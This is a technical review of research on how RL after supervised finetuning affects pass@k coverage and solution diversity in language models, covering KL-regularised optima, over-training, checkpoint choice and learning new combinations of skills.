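| Geometry | 0.05 | 7.42 | 0.056 |
| Checking cases | 0.05 | 7.42 | 0.056 |
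| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Pass@1 rises from 0.90 to 0.999, but algebra is still 16 times as likely as geometry. Sixteen correct solutions would include an average of 2.2 of the three methods both before and after RL. Dang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with a KL penalty towards the initial policy also preserves the relative proportions of correct answers if it converges.

The model's samples as a whole can still become more varied. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns probability 0.9 to one wrong answer and 0.1 to one right answer. Raising the right answer's probability to 0.5 increases the entropy of the model's output but adds no variety among correct solutions.

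These results are discouraging for recovering diversity after SFT. Suppose the base model used each of three methods with probability 0.30, and SFT shifted these probabilities to 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05. RL with a penalty towards the SFT checkpoint has an optimum that keeps the new proportions, however long training continues. The optimum depends on the reference model, not on where training starts, so with a penalty towards the base model instead, each method would have a probability of about 0.333 at the optimum. Dang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it takes the initial policy as the reference. The formula also does not show that training would reach this optimum from a policy that rarely samples two of the methods.

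Researchers disagree about whether to describe the KL-regularised optimum as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the formula as a guarantee against collapse, since every answer the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that optimising this objective correctly naturally produces collapse. They found that the target distribution tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, and that reversing the KL divergence does not prevent this.

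An answer with a probability above zero may still be outside the model's effective support. According to the formula, the ratio between two answers' probabilities at the optimum is their ratio in the reference model multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). With β = 0.01, a reward difference of just 0.1 multiplies the reference ratio by about 22,000, which shifts probability heavily toward the higher-reward answer. When both answers pass the same right-or-wrong check, the factor is 1, so the objective preserves any imbalance between them in the reference model instead of causing a collapse itself.

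*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. At the optimum, the ratios between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers are the same for any positive β, so tuning would affect these ratios only during training, before the model reaches the optimum. This could still be important, since a weak penalty may do little to correct random drift before training ends.

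### Correct answers that the samples miss

The formula assumes that every correct answer receives its reward, but training can reward only the ones that the model samples. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, proved a consequence of this limitation in a simple setting. They assume that the base model produces a fixed set of samples and that an automatic check gives the correct ones a reward of 1. All other answers have an estimated reward of 0, including correct ones that the model did not sample. RL then finds the KL-regularised optimum for these estimated rewards.

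Under these assumptions, a correct answer that starts out more likely is at least as likely to gain probability as one that starts out less likely. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. Suppose the samples in the earlier example include algebra and geometry but not checking cases. With β = 0.2, the optimum is then 0.940 for algebra, 0.059 for geometry and 0.0004 for checking cases. Checking cases started at 0.05, so its probability has fallen by a factor of more than 100, the same factor as for the wrong answer. At that starting probability, eight samples would leave out checking cases 66% of the time, while 64 samples would leave it out only about 4% of the time.

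Gai and colleagues also prove a result they call reinforcement bias. If training rewards every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. In the example, when all three methods are rewarded, algebra's probability rises by 0.088 and geometry's by 0.0055. Both methods become 11% more likely, so their ratio stays at 16 to 1, although the researchers say that the unequal gains amplify the model's existing preferences. Reinforcement bias is therefore the same result as the preserved ratios in Dang and colleagues' KL theorem. It cannot by itself reduce variety among correct solutions, which in this model is lost through selection bias.

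Drawing all the samples at the start probably exaggerates the problem. GRPO draws new samples throughout training, so a method missing from one group may appear in the next and regain some probability. Dang and colleagues' KL theorem, however, overstates how much the penalty would help a language model, because it uses the exact gradient of the penalty over all arms. A language model has too many possible answers to compute that gradient exactly, so training estimates the penalty from samples. Those samples seldom include an answer that has become rare, so the estimated penalty does little to restore it.

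### From a bandit to a language model

None of these theorems implies that pass@k will fall on the problem the model trains on. A policy that always chooses the same good arm still has perfect coverage. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@k cannot fall at any k, as Wu and colleagues prove. For example, if the model solves a problem with probability 0.001, the optimum with β = 0.2 raises that probability to 0.13 and pass@8 from 0.8% to 67%.

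In practice, RL-trained models do lose coverage, which the exact optimum cannot explain. Wu and colleagues compared several of these models with their starting checkpoints, drawing at least 1,024 samples per problem in their main comparisons. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model from a long GRPO run with a KL penalty, solved 48 problems that its starting checkpoint had missed but failed on 175 that the checkpoint had solved. Chance would account for some of these differences, since a model can solve a problem once in thousands of attempts and miss it in the next set, but it would not normally produce so many more losses than gains.

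What the bandit leaves out is other problems. Its arms have separate scores, and an update on one problem has no effect on any other. In a network, all problems share the same parameters. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how a GRPO update on one problem, Q′, changes the probabilities of answers to another problem, Q. To a first approximation, and leaving out sampling noise, the change for an answer y is

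Δ log π(y|Q) ≈ η Σ_j π(y_j|Q′) A_j ⟨∇ log π(y|Q), ∇ log π(y_j|Q′)⟩.

The sum runs over the possible answers y_j to Q′, and A_j is the advantage of y_j. The last factor is an inner product of two gradients, which is positive if the parameter changes that make y_j more likely on Q′ also make y more likely on Q, and negative if they make y less likely. This inner product would always be zero in a set of separate bandits.

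Through this transfer, a loss of variety on the training problems can reduce coverage on new ones. Suppose RL rewards algebra on many training problems until the model uses it almost everywhere, including on a new problem that only geometry can solve. If the probability of using geometry on that problem falls from 0.05 to 0.001, pass@32 drops from 81% to 3%.

Transfer can also work in the opposite direction. RL on moderately difficult problems might make a model better at arithmetic or at checking its own work, which would make correct solutions more likely on harder problems that it almost never solved before. An answer can therefore gain probability without ever appearing in a training sample. The claim by Lochab and colleagues that a solution below the sampling threshold "cannot recover" is true only if nothing the model learns from other answers carries over to that solution. The equation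 allows both outcomes, and which is stronger depends on the model and on how closely the training problems resemble the new ones.

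## Reinforcement learning from lightly and heavily finetuned checkpoints

To test how much of SFT's damage remained after RL, Dang and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in one SFT run of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, gave each the same RL training on another 30,000 reworded problems, and measured pass@k on GSM8K. Pass@1 kept improving during RL, but pass@k at larger k could continue to fall, so RL did not reliably return the model to the peak it had reached early in SFT. They present these results as curves without a table of values, so the size of the decline is hard to judge.

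The paper is also unclear about which algorithm it used. Its description of the methods names GRPO, but the caption to these curves names PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group's average. Both algorithms reinforce only answers the model samples, so the general argument about rare answers applies either way. But Dang and colleagues' theorems about collapse cover only REINFORCE and GRPO, not PPO.

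The choice of training problems probably made recovery harder. The RL problems were rewordings of benchmark training questions that the model had seen many times during SFT. The model could presumably solve a large share of them almost every time, which would have left GRPO few groups with both correct and incorrect answers to learn from. RL on new problems might have changed the model more.

In a separate comparison, Dang and colleagues ran GRPO from the final SFT checkpoint and from the earlier checkpoint with the highest pass@4. They trained Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K problems and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on MATH problems. Pass@1 rose more slowly from the final checkpoint than from the early one, although the final checkpoint had the higher pass@1 before RL. The researchers attribute the slow progress to the final checkpoint's low coverage.

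### How much less an over-trained model gains

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a larger model and published the numbers. They used EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model whose developers kept evaluation data out of its pretraining, and finetuned it on mathematics for 2 or 32 epochs. The learning rate stayed constant, so the two checkpoints differ only in how long SFT lasted. The table also includes a checkpoint with too little SFT. The table's last column is the sum of the two columns before it. All pass@k figures are percentages on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

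| SFT checkpoint | Training loss | Token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@k minus pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7 | 13.7 | 23.4 |
| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 30.5 |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 27.0 |

The first part of SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@k. The next thirty epochs raised pass@1 by 0.6 points but lowered pass@k by 3.5 points.

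The drop in token entropy is larger than it looks because entropy adds up over an answer. Assuming the usual natural-log units, a 100-token answer with an average entropy of 0.184 per token is as uncertain as an even choice among roughly 98 million texts. At 0.024 per token, it is as uncertain as a choice among 11. Most of the 98 million texts would be rewordings of a much smaller number of solutions, so these figures do not measure how many different methods the model can produce. They do suggest that an RL algorithm would have little to choose from when it samples the over-trained model.

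Liu and colleagues then trained both models with GRPO, using eight samples per problem. They averaged pass@1 over five mathematics benchmarks, which resemble the training data, and over three tests of science and general knowledge, which do not.

| SFT checkpoint | Mathematics, before → after RL | Gain | Unfamiliar tests, before → after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 10.8 → 20.0 | 9.2 | 7.4 → 14.1 | 6.7 |
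| 32 epochs | 11.8 → 17.5 | 5.7 | 8.3 → 12.2 | 3.9 |

The model with 32 epochs of SFT started RL ahead of the 2-epoch model on both averages and finished behind on both. If RL mainly turns pass@k into pass@1, this is partly because the 32-epoch model started with a smaller gap between the two and so had less to gain. Its gain was also a smaller share of that gap. On MATH-500, RL raised its pass@1 by 6.2 points, or 55% of its original gap, compared with 10.5 points, or 69%, for the 2-epoch model.

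Some of the gain on the unfamiliar tests may reflect better formatting or more finished answers rather than better reasoning about unfamiliar subjects. The three tests are multiple-choice, and both models scored below random guessing on all of them, even after RL. On GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, the 2-epoch model rose from 5.3% to 13.2%. A model can score that low only if many of its responses contain no answer that the grader accepts.

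Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations that require software tools. After RL on the retail tasks, the moderately finetuned model succeeded on 78.3% of them and the over-trained one on 70.3%. The over-trained model did better on the airline tasks, at 19.9% against 16.1%, although Liu and colleagues write that it trailed on both. On the three unfamiliar tests, the two models' averages were nearly equal, at 60.3 and 59.9. For this stronger model, the harm from over-training is clear only on the tasks used for RL.

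### Large gradients and small weight changes

During RL, the over-trained EvoLM model had much larger gradients than the moderately trained one, but its weights moved less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues describe this as a loss of plasticity, meaning that further training is less able to improve the model.

Large gradients can go with small weight changes because of how common optimisers work. Adam, the usual choice for language models, changes each weight by roughly

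η m / √v,

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If the gradient is 0.1 at every step, m / √v is 1 and the weight moves by the full η each time. If the gradient alternates between +10 and −10, m stays close to zero while √v is 10, so the weight hardly moves. The second gradient is a hundred times larger but has no consistent direction.

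Liu and colleagues argue that excessive SFT leaves a model in a sharp region of parameter space, where small changes to the weights greatly change its output. Gradients in such a region can be large and change direction after every step. This would produce the pattern they observed, but confirming it would require tracking the gradients' direction as well as their size.

Overconfidence alone would not make the gradients larger. When a model samples a token to which it gave probability p, the gradient for that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is close to zero for a confident model. The large gradients must come from something else, such as scores that have become very sensitive to the weights. Liu and colleagues found that 32 epochs of finetuning had moved a small subset of weights especially far from their base-model values, which is consistent with that explanation.

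The KL penalty in these runs may also have limited the over-trained model. RL usually takes the checkpoint it starts from as the reference model, and an over-trained checkpoint gives alternative tokens very little probability. Raising their probability therefore incurs a larger penalty at the same coefficient. Suppose RL raises an alternative token's probability to 0.1 and all other tokens keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence at that token position is 0.021 if the reference gave the token a probability of 0.05, and 0.367, about 18 times as much, if the reference gave it 0.001.

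RL moved the weights much less than the preceding SFT had, so it did not return them to their values before SFT. However, the distance between weights is a poor guide to behavior. These small changes raised the over-trained model's average mathematics score by about half and nearly doubled the other model's.

### Why eight epochs can beat two and then lose

If RL can reverse the ranking of two SFT checkpoints, developers need something better than SFT accuracy to choose between them. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, looked for a better predictor by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the amount of SFT and the choice of examples, then trained the models with GRPO. They scored the final models by pass@1 averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

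In one set of Llama-3-8B models, pass@1 after SFT explained only 43% of the variance in pass@1 after RL. Pass@64 and the loss on held-out reasoning examples, both measured before RL, predicted it better. The table gives the rank correlation between the score predicted from each measurement and the actual score after RL, where 1 means the models are ranked in the correct order.

| What varied during SFT | Model | SFT pass@1 | Held-out loss | SFT pass@64 |
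|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Kang and colleagues did not use held-out loss when the choice of training examples varied. A model trained on short solutions, for instance, may have a high loss on long ones because they look different, even if it has not become overconfident.

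These correlations are high, but each comes from only 10 to 17 SFT variants. The study also excludes its third model family, Qwen3-4B, from the quantitative tests because its scores after RL were close together regardless of the SFT it had received. The result is good evidence for two models on mathematics, but it may not hold for models already trained extensively on reasoning.

Repeating training examples can make SFT accuracy a misleading guide to performance after RL. Kang and colleagues report that Mistral-Nemo-12B scored higher after SFT with eight epochs on the same data than with two, but visibly lower after RL. In the caption for the same experiment, they more cautiously describe the final score as levelling off after two epochs, while the SFT score improved for up to four. In both accounts, the additional epochs improved the SFT score but not the final one. For Qwen3-4B, more epochs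 lowered the final score.

A simplified example can explain this reversal. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. After two epochs, a model solves each easy problem with probability 0.60 and each hard problem with probability 0.10. After eight epochs, it puts more probability on its most likely answers, which are usually right on easy problems and wrong on hard ones, so the probabilities of solving them become 0.90 and 0.002.

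| SFT | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Hard problems with a mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 0.35 | 1.00 | 81% |
| 8 epochs | 0.45 | 0.56 | 3% |

The eight-epoch model is ten points better with one sample. But on the hard half, it would almost never produce the mixed groups that GRPO needs, even with the 16 samples per problem that Kang and colleagues used. If RL raised the success rate to 0.95 on all problems that often produced mixed groups, the two-epoch model would finish at 0.95 and the eight-epoch model at about 0.48. Real differences are much smaller, partly because what a model learns on easy problems can help it with hard ones.

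The example also shows why pass@64 predicts the final score so well. It counts problems that the model solves rarely but often enough for RL to find and reinforce the right answer. Held-out loss reflects something similar, since it rises as the model assigns less probability to valid solutions other than its most likely ones.

Kang and colleagues ran RL without a KL penalty, so a penalty that holds the model close to its SFT checkpoint cannot be the only reason over-training hurts. They included a small bonus for token entropy, but it did not remove the harm.

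Some repetition was useful. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL, with the same SFT compute. SFT on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than SFT on random examples but, like training for many epochs, often led to a worse score after RL. The shortest solutions were closer to what the models already wrote. Like the easy problems that Chen, Raventós and colleagues found harmful late in SFT, they may have strengthened the models' existing tendencies more than they taught anything new.

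Conversely, a model with low accuracy before RL can do well after it. When Liu and colleagues repaired their over-trained model by averaging it with the base model and resetting selected neurons, its average score over all eight benchmarks fell from 10.0 to 5.4. After RL, the repaired model scored 17.5, slightly above the 17.0 of the model with two epochs of SFT.

### Choosing a checkpoint for RL

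Two 2026 projects chose intermediate SFT checkpoints after RL from later ones went badly. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. Early in SFT, the model called the tool often but with little benefit, its accuracy dropped, and more of its answers hit the length limit. As SFT continued, the calls became more useful, and both pass@1 and pass@8 rose. Performance eventually levelled off or declined, which the researchers attribute to the model copying incidental features of its teacher's solutions, such as their length.

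Cheng and colleagues ran RL from the SFT checkpoints after epochs 1, 8 and 16. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 ended in training collapse, a breakdown of the RL process that is distinct from diversity collapse. The run from epoch 8 remained stable, even though its checkpoint had a lower pass@1 than the epoch-16 checkpoint when RL began. They recommend using pass@k and the length of sampled answers to decide when to stop SFT.

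RL failed at epoch 1 because the model was already using the tool often but had not learned to use it well, and RL reinforced its bad habits. The researchers found a numerical problem at epoch 16. RL systems commonly generate samples with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch was about five times as large for the epoch-16 checkpoint as for the epoch-8 one.

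The mismatch matters most for very improbable tokens, because policy-gradient updates depend on ratios between probabilities. A discrepancy of 0.001 hardly affects a token with probability 0.5 but doubles the probability of one at 0.001. Cheng and colleagues suggest that text returned by the tool, which the model did not write itself, makes an overfitted model more likely to produce improbable tokens. Over-training can therefore damage RL even when the model's answers are still varied. The problem may be specific to tool use, since the experiment covers three checkpoints of one model.

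Sun (2026), in *SignalReasoner*, reports a similar choice for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on wireless communications problems. The held-out loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 during SFT, then rose gradually to about 0.71. RL from the final checkpoint led to noticeably lower accuracy than RL from an earlier one, so Sun used an intermediate checkpoint for all the main experiments. Sun's explanation is that the final model had too little entropy left to explore, but this is a conjecture, and the paper gives no figures for the comparison. The rise in held-out loss before the final checkpoint fits Kang and colleagues' finding that such a rise is a warning sign.

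Sun also ran RL directly on the base model, which tests whether SFT was worth doing. SFT raised accuracy from 12.4% to 28.8% before RL. After GRPO, the models with and without SFT were practically tied, at 34.4% and 34.5%. With GSPO and GMPO, two variants of GRPO, the models with SFT finished 2.9 and 4.5 points ahead. On a test of 800 problems, the smaller of those differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the advantage SFT gave this model disappeared after RL, even with a checkpoint chosen to suit RL.

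### Final accuracy and lost coverage

Liu and colleagues cite two 2025 papers by Jin and colleagues, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* and *RL Is Neither a Panacea nor a Mirage*, for the finding that RL can partly reverse the forgetting caused by SFT, meaning the loss of performance on tasks unlike the SFT data. RL does this only from a suitable range of SFT checkpoints, which is consistent with the other evidence for stopping SFT at an intermediate point. This recovery differs from a return of pass@k, because a model can regain its accuracy on a task while its samples remain narrow.

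Of these experiments, only those by Dang et al. track pass@k through RL from successive SFT checkpoints. Liu et al., Kang et al. and Cheng et al. use pass@k to describe or select models before RL, then judge RL mainly by final accuracy or training stability. Those measures suit a developer who wants the best single answer, but they cannot show whether coverage returned to its earlier peak.

Liu and colleagues' MATH-500 figures don't settle whether RL restored the over-trained model's lost coverage. Recovery would require a pass@k after RL of at least 30.5%, the pass@k of the 2-epoch checkpoint. Pass@k can never be lower than pass@1, so a pass@1 that high would prove recovery by itself, but the over-trained model's pass@1 after RL was only 22.0%. Its pass@k would therefore have to be at least 8.5 points higher than its pass@1. That gap was 11.2 points before RL, so the model recovered its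 lost coverage only if RL shrank the gap by no more than about a quarter.

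## When reinforcement learning does raise pass@k

Some studies find that RL preserves or raises pass@k. These results conflict with Dang and colleagues' claim less than they appear to, because the studies start from different checkpoints and most measure pass@k only for small k. A model can also gain coverage by learning something new rather than by regaining what SFT removed.

### Ten samples from distilled models

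The most direct challenge comes from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), who re-tested published reasoning models under a common protocol in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They compared each of four finetuned models with the model it was trained from, at k = 1, 5 and 10, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. They found no consistent diversity collapse, and reported that drops in pass@k came alongside occasional drops in pass@1.

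The table averages their reported changes over the three contests, in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B | SFT | +7.8 | +10.3 | +11.2 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | +6.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought | RL | +3.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Open-RS3 | RL | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 |

Almost all of the total gain at k = 10 in these results comes from S1.1-7B, which learned from reasoning traces by SFT, without RL. Hochlehnert and colleagues nevertheless present the results as evidence about RL-trained models. The three RL-trained models show sharpening, with average gains of 3.2 points at pass@1, zero at pass@5 and 0.2 at pass@10.

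Pass@k also fell in some cases where pass@1 rose. On AIME 2024, II-Thought gained 2.5 points at pass@1 but lost 3.6 at pass@10. On AMC 2023, DeepScaleR gained 6.1 and lost 1.7 on the same two measures. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC, so these losses are too small to prove a collapse, and the small gains elsewhere do not rule one out.

RL had barely changed Open-RS3, so that model was unlikely to show a collapse. In their wider evaluation, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most RL on distilled models did not significantly improve pass@1. RL had a much clearer effect on Qwen2.5 base models, raising one 1.5B model's MATH-500 score from 51.7% to 73.5%, but the pass@k comparison includes none of those models.

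The reference checkpoint for all three RL-trained models was R1-Distill-1.5B, one of DeepSeek's finetuned Qwen models. The comparison can therefore test whether RL narrows a finetuned model further, but not whether RL restores anything that SFT removed.

Ten samples are enough to detect a severe collapse, and there was none. A loss on rarely solved problems is harder to detect with so few samples. If RL cut the success rate on a tenth of a benchmark's problems from 2% to 0.2% and left the rest unchanged, pass@10 would drop by only 1.6 points, about half an AIME problem, while pass@256 would drop by 5.9.

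### RL straight from pretraining

If SFT causes the narrowing, RL might behave differently on a model that has had no SFT. To test this, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints during training. From each checkpoint they ran GRPO directly, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO. Each training problem had about 23 worked solutions, but SFT normally used only one, chosen at random.

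Direct RL, without SFT first, raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and it also raised pass@8 and pass@32. In the usual pipeline, SFT raised pass@32 by a large amount, and RL then lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL expands a base model's coverage and that the sharpening reported elsewhere arises only when RL follows SFT.

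Their measurements support a weaker conclusion. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL roughly matched both SFT alone and SFT followed by RL at pass@8 and pass@32. Direct RL started from a raw checkpoint's low pass@32, whereas the other RL runs started from the higher pass@32 that SFT had already produced. If SFT had seriously restricted what RL could find, SFT followed by RL should have ended lower than direct RL.

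Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, which left RL to refine them. This explanation fits the similar end points. Because SFT increased pass@k in their experiment, their result provides little evidence about models whose pass@k SFT has reduced.

The variety of the SFT data mattered more at high k. SFT alone, using all 23 or so solutions per problem, beat both direct RL and the usual pipeline at pass@8 and pass@32. Adding RL to that model gave the best pass@1. Bansal and colleagues also computed an RL update and an SFT update from the same weights at every step and averaged the two. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint, but a lower pass@1 than direct RL or SFT.

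Some of the increase in pass@32 may come from learning how to present an answer rather than from better reasoning. The raw checkpoints could not reliably follow a question-and-answer format, so Bansal and colleagues gave them eight worked examples in the prompt. The trained models needed no examples, and the RL reward included partial credit for correct formatting. All models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which may also have lowered the raw checkpoints' scores, since a higher temperature often works better for larger k.

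Results from the earliest checkpoints also depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the main results show the favorable runs. In one unfavorable run at 4 billion tokens, the model learned mostly to earn the formatting credit, and its pass@32 fell.

On the harder MATH problems, direct RL still improved on the raw checkpoints but stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Pretraining a larger, 4-billion-parameter model did not close the gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining brought direct RL level with SFT.

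Olmo 3's RL-Zero models provide a second test of direct RL, on a stronger base model with far more pretraining. Karouzos and colleagues found that these models kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity, measured by embedding distance. On algebra problems from MATH, the six RL-Zero models had a slightly higher pass@16 than the base model, between 77.4% and 80.8% compared with 75.6%, though 16 is a small k.

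RL had changed these models much less than the other Olmo 3 training did. Taking the most likely token at every step, they solved between 49.8% and 61.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56.0% for the base model and about 93% for Think. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics reached only 83.2% even with a majority vote over 16 samples. These models probably kept so much diversity partly because they learned so little. The reward also mattered, as the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

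### From 32 samples to hundreds

Yue and colleagues found that base models often overtook RL-trained ones at large k, and that coverage often shrank as RL continued. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability, and concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning paths that the RL-trained models used. Six RL algorithms performed similarly, and all left single-sample accuracy far below the base model's coverage. However, finetuning on a stronger model's answers could add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

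This does not contradict the gain in pass@32 that Bansal and colleagues found, because the same change to a model can raise pass@32 and lower pass@256. For example, suppose a base model solves every problem in a hard set in 2% of its samples, and RL raises that rate to 50% on three-quarters of the problems but reduces it to zero on the rest. If samples are independent, pass@32 rises from about 48% to 75%, while pass@256 falls from about 99% to 75%.

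| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 48% | 99% |
| After RL | 38% | 75% | 75% |

At 32 samples per problem, RL's gains on problems it made easier outweigh its losses on problems the model no longer solves. At 256, the base model already solves nearly every problem, so the comparison shows only the losses.

The models also differ in how much coverage they have left to gain. A small model partway through pretraining fails on many grade-school problems even with 32 attempts, so RL can add coverage. A finished base model solves many benchmark problems within a few hundred attempts, which leaves less coverage for RL to add and more for it to remove. This would explain why the two studies disagree, but neither ran the same RL on weak and strong models and measured both up to a large k. Bansal and colleagues' results beyond k = 32 could look more like Yue and colleagues'.

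The perplexity result shows that the base model could have written the RL-trained model's typical answers, but it is weaker evidence about rare ones. A model might gain a handful of solutions that its base would almost never produce. A claim of new ability depends on those solutions, but they would have little effect on an average over all the model's output.

Yue and colleagues tested existing RL methods, and longer training might have given a different result. The best evidence on this is ProRL-1.5B-v2, which was trained with a long RL run. Wu and colleagues found that it lost more than three times as many problems as it gained. Long training may have added some solutions, but it did not increase coverage overall.

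### New combinations of known skills

RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before if it already has the skills they require. According to Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, Yuan and colleagues showed this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They trained models on individual functions such as f and g, but not on the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and the ability carried over to new settings.

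Qu proposes measuring, before RL begins, how often the model produces a complete correct solution (full-solution support) and how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to take (primitive coverage). If both are high, RL mainly makes existing solutions more frequent. If the model can carry out the steps but rarely produces a complete correct solution, the task is composition-limited. If it also can't reliably carry out some of the steps, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs other training before RL.

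To test this, Qu gave three small models a task with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, applying F and then G gives 82134 and then 12134. Applying G first gives 78213 and then 82137. Each test problem required two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. An automatic check covered every intermediate string as well as the final one, so a model could not get credit for a lucky guess.

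Qu first used SFT to train the models on F and G separately, until they performed each almost perfectly. Some versions were also trained on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. All versions then received the same GRPO training, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table gives success rates on 150 new problems before and after RL. The rates after RL are averages over three runs.

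| Model | Mixed examples | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
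| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |

Without mixed examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing from RL, even though they could perform each of the two operations. Gemma had also failed on every test problem before RL, but it improved greatly. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. A few correct solutions among 128,000 samples seem to have been enough for learning to start.

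These are clear cases of expansion at k = 64, but drawing more samples from the trained models helped little. Gemma's pass@64 was 50.0%, barely above its pass@1 of 47.6%. Averaged over the three runs, it solved about half the problems almost every time and the other half almost never. RL had added a skill that the model applied consistently.

When reinforcement learning rewards only complete solutions, a model that never produces one gets no reward to learn from, however close it comes. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and the model must choose and carry out the right operation at each. If its chance of doing so is 10% per step, it produces a complete solution about once in 10,000 attempts, and a run that draws 100,000 samples will contain about ten. If the chance is 1% per step, it succeeds about once in 100 million attempts, and the same run will almost certainly contain no complete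 solutions. This can happen even if the model can carry out every operation perfectly, because it may almost never choose the right one next.

Once a correct solution appears, learning can accelerate, because the update can also make correct combinations more likely on other problems, and more groups then contain a success. The bandit theorems leave out this transfer between problems, which helps in this case.

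Drawing more samples per problem makes rare solutions easier to find, but it may not raise the model's peak performance. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on problems that it solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts, using groups of either 5 or 64 samples. Both runs reached similar peaks in pass@1 and pass@8. With larger groups, the model learned more from each problem but used computing power less efficiently. The result applies to problems that the model solves occasionally, so it does not show whether larger groups would help the Qwen models that never succeeded.

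For models that never succeed, Qu suggests examples of complete combinations, partial help with a solution, rewards for intermediate steps, or a curriculum that builds up to the hard problems. A curriculum is also the approach in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a reply to Yue and colleagues that argues RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

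Qu's experiments support measuring complete solutions better than they support measuring individual skills. Models taught only F, with no mixed examples, never improved. With 300 mixed examples, RL raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%, although they still almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. They had apparently learned to use G only as part of a longer solution. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that measuring individual skills adds anything to measuring complete solutions. Whether the model sometimes solved the training problems predicted success, but a test set of 150 problems was too small to show whether Gemma did.

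### Recovery or new learning

A gain in coverage is recovery only if the model had that coverage at an earlier checkpoint and lost it. The gains from direct RL and from Qu's combinations are therefore new learning, because the models had not solved those problems more often before. The RL-trained models that Hochlehnert and colleagues and Yue and colleagues studied show sharpening or loss relative to their starting checkpoints, so they are not examples of recovery either.

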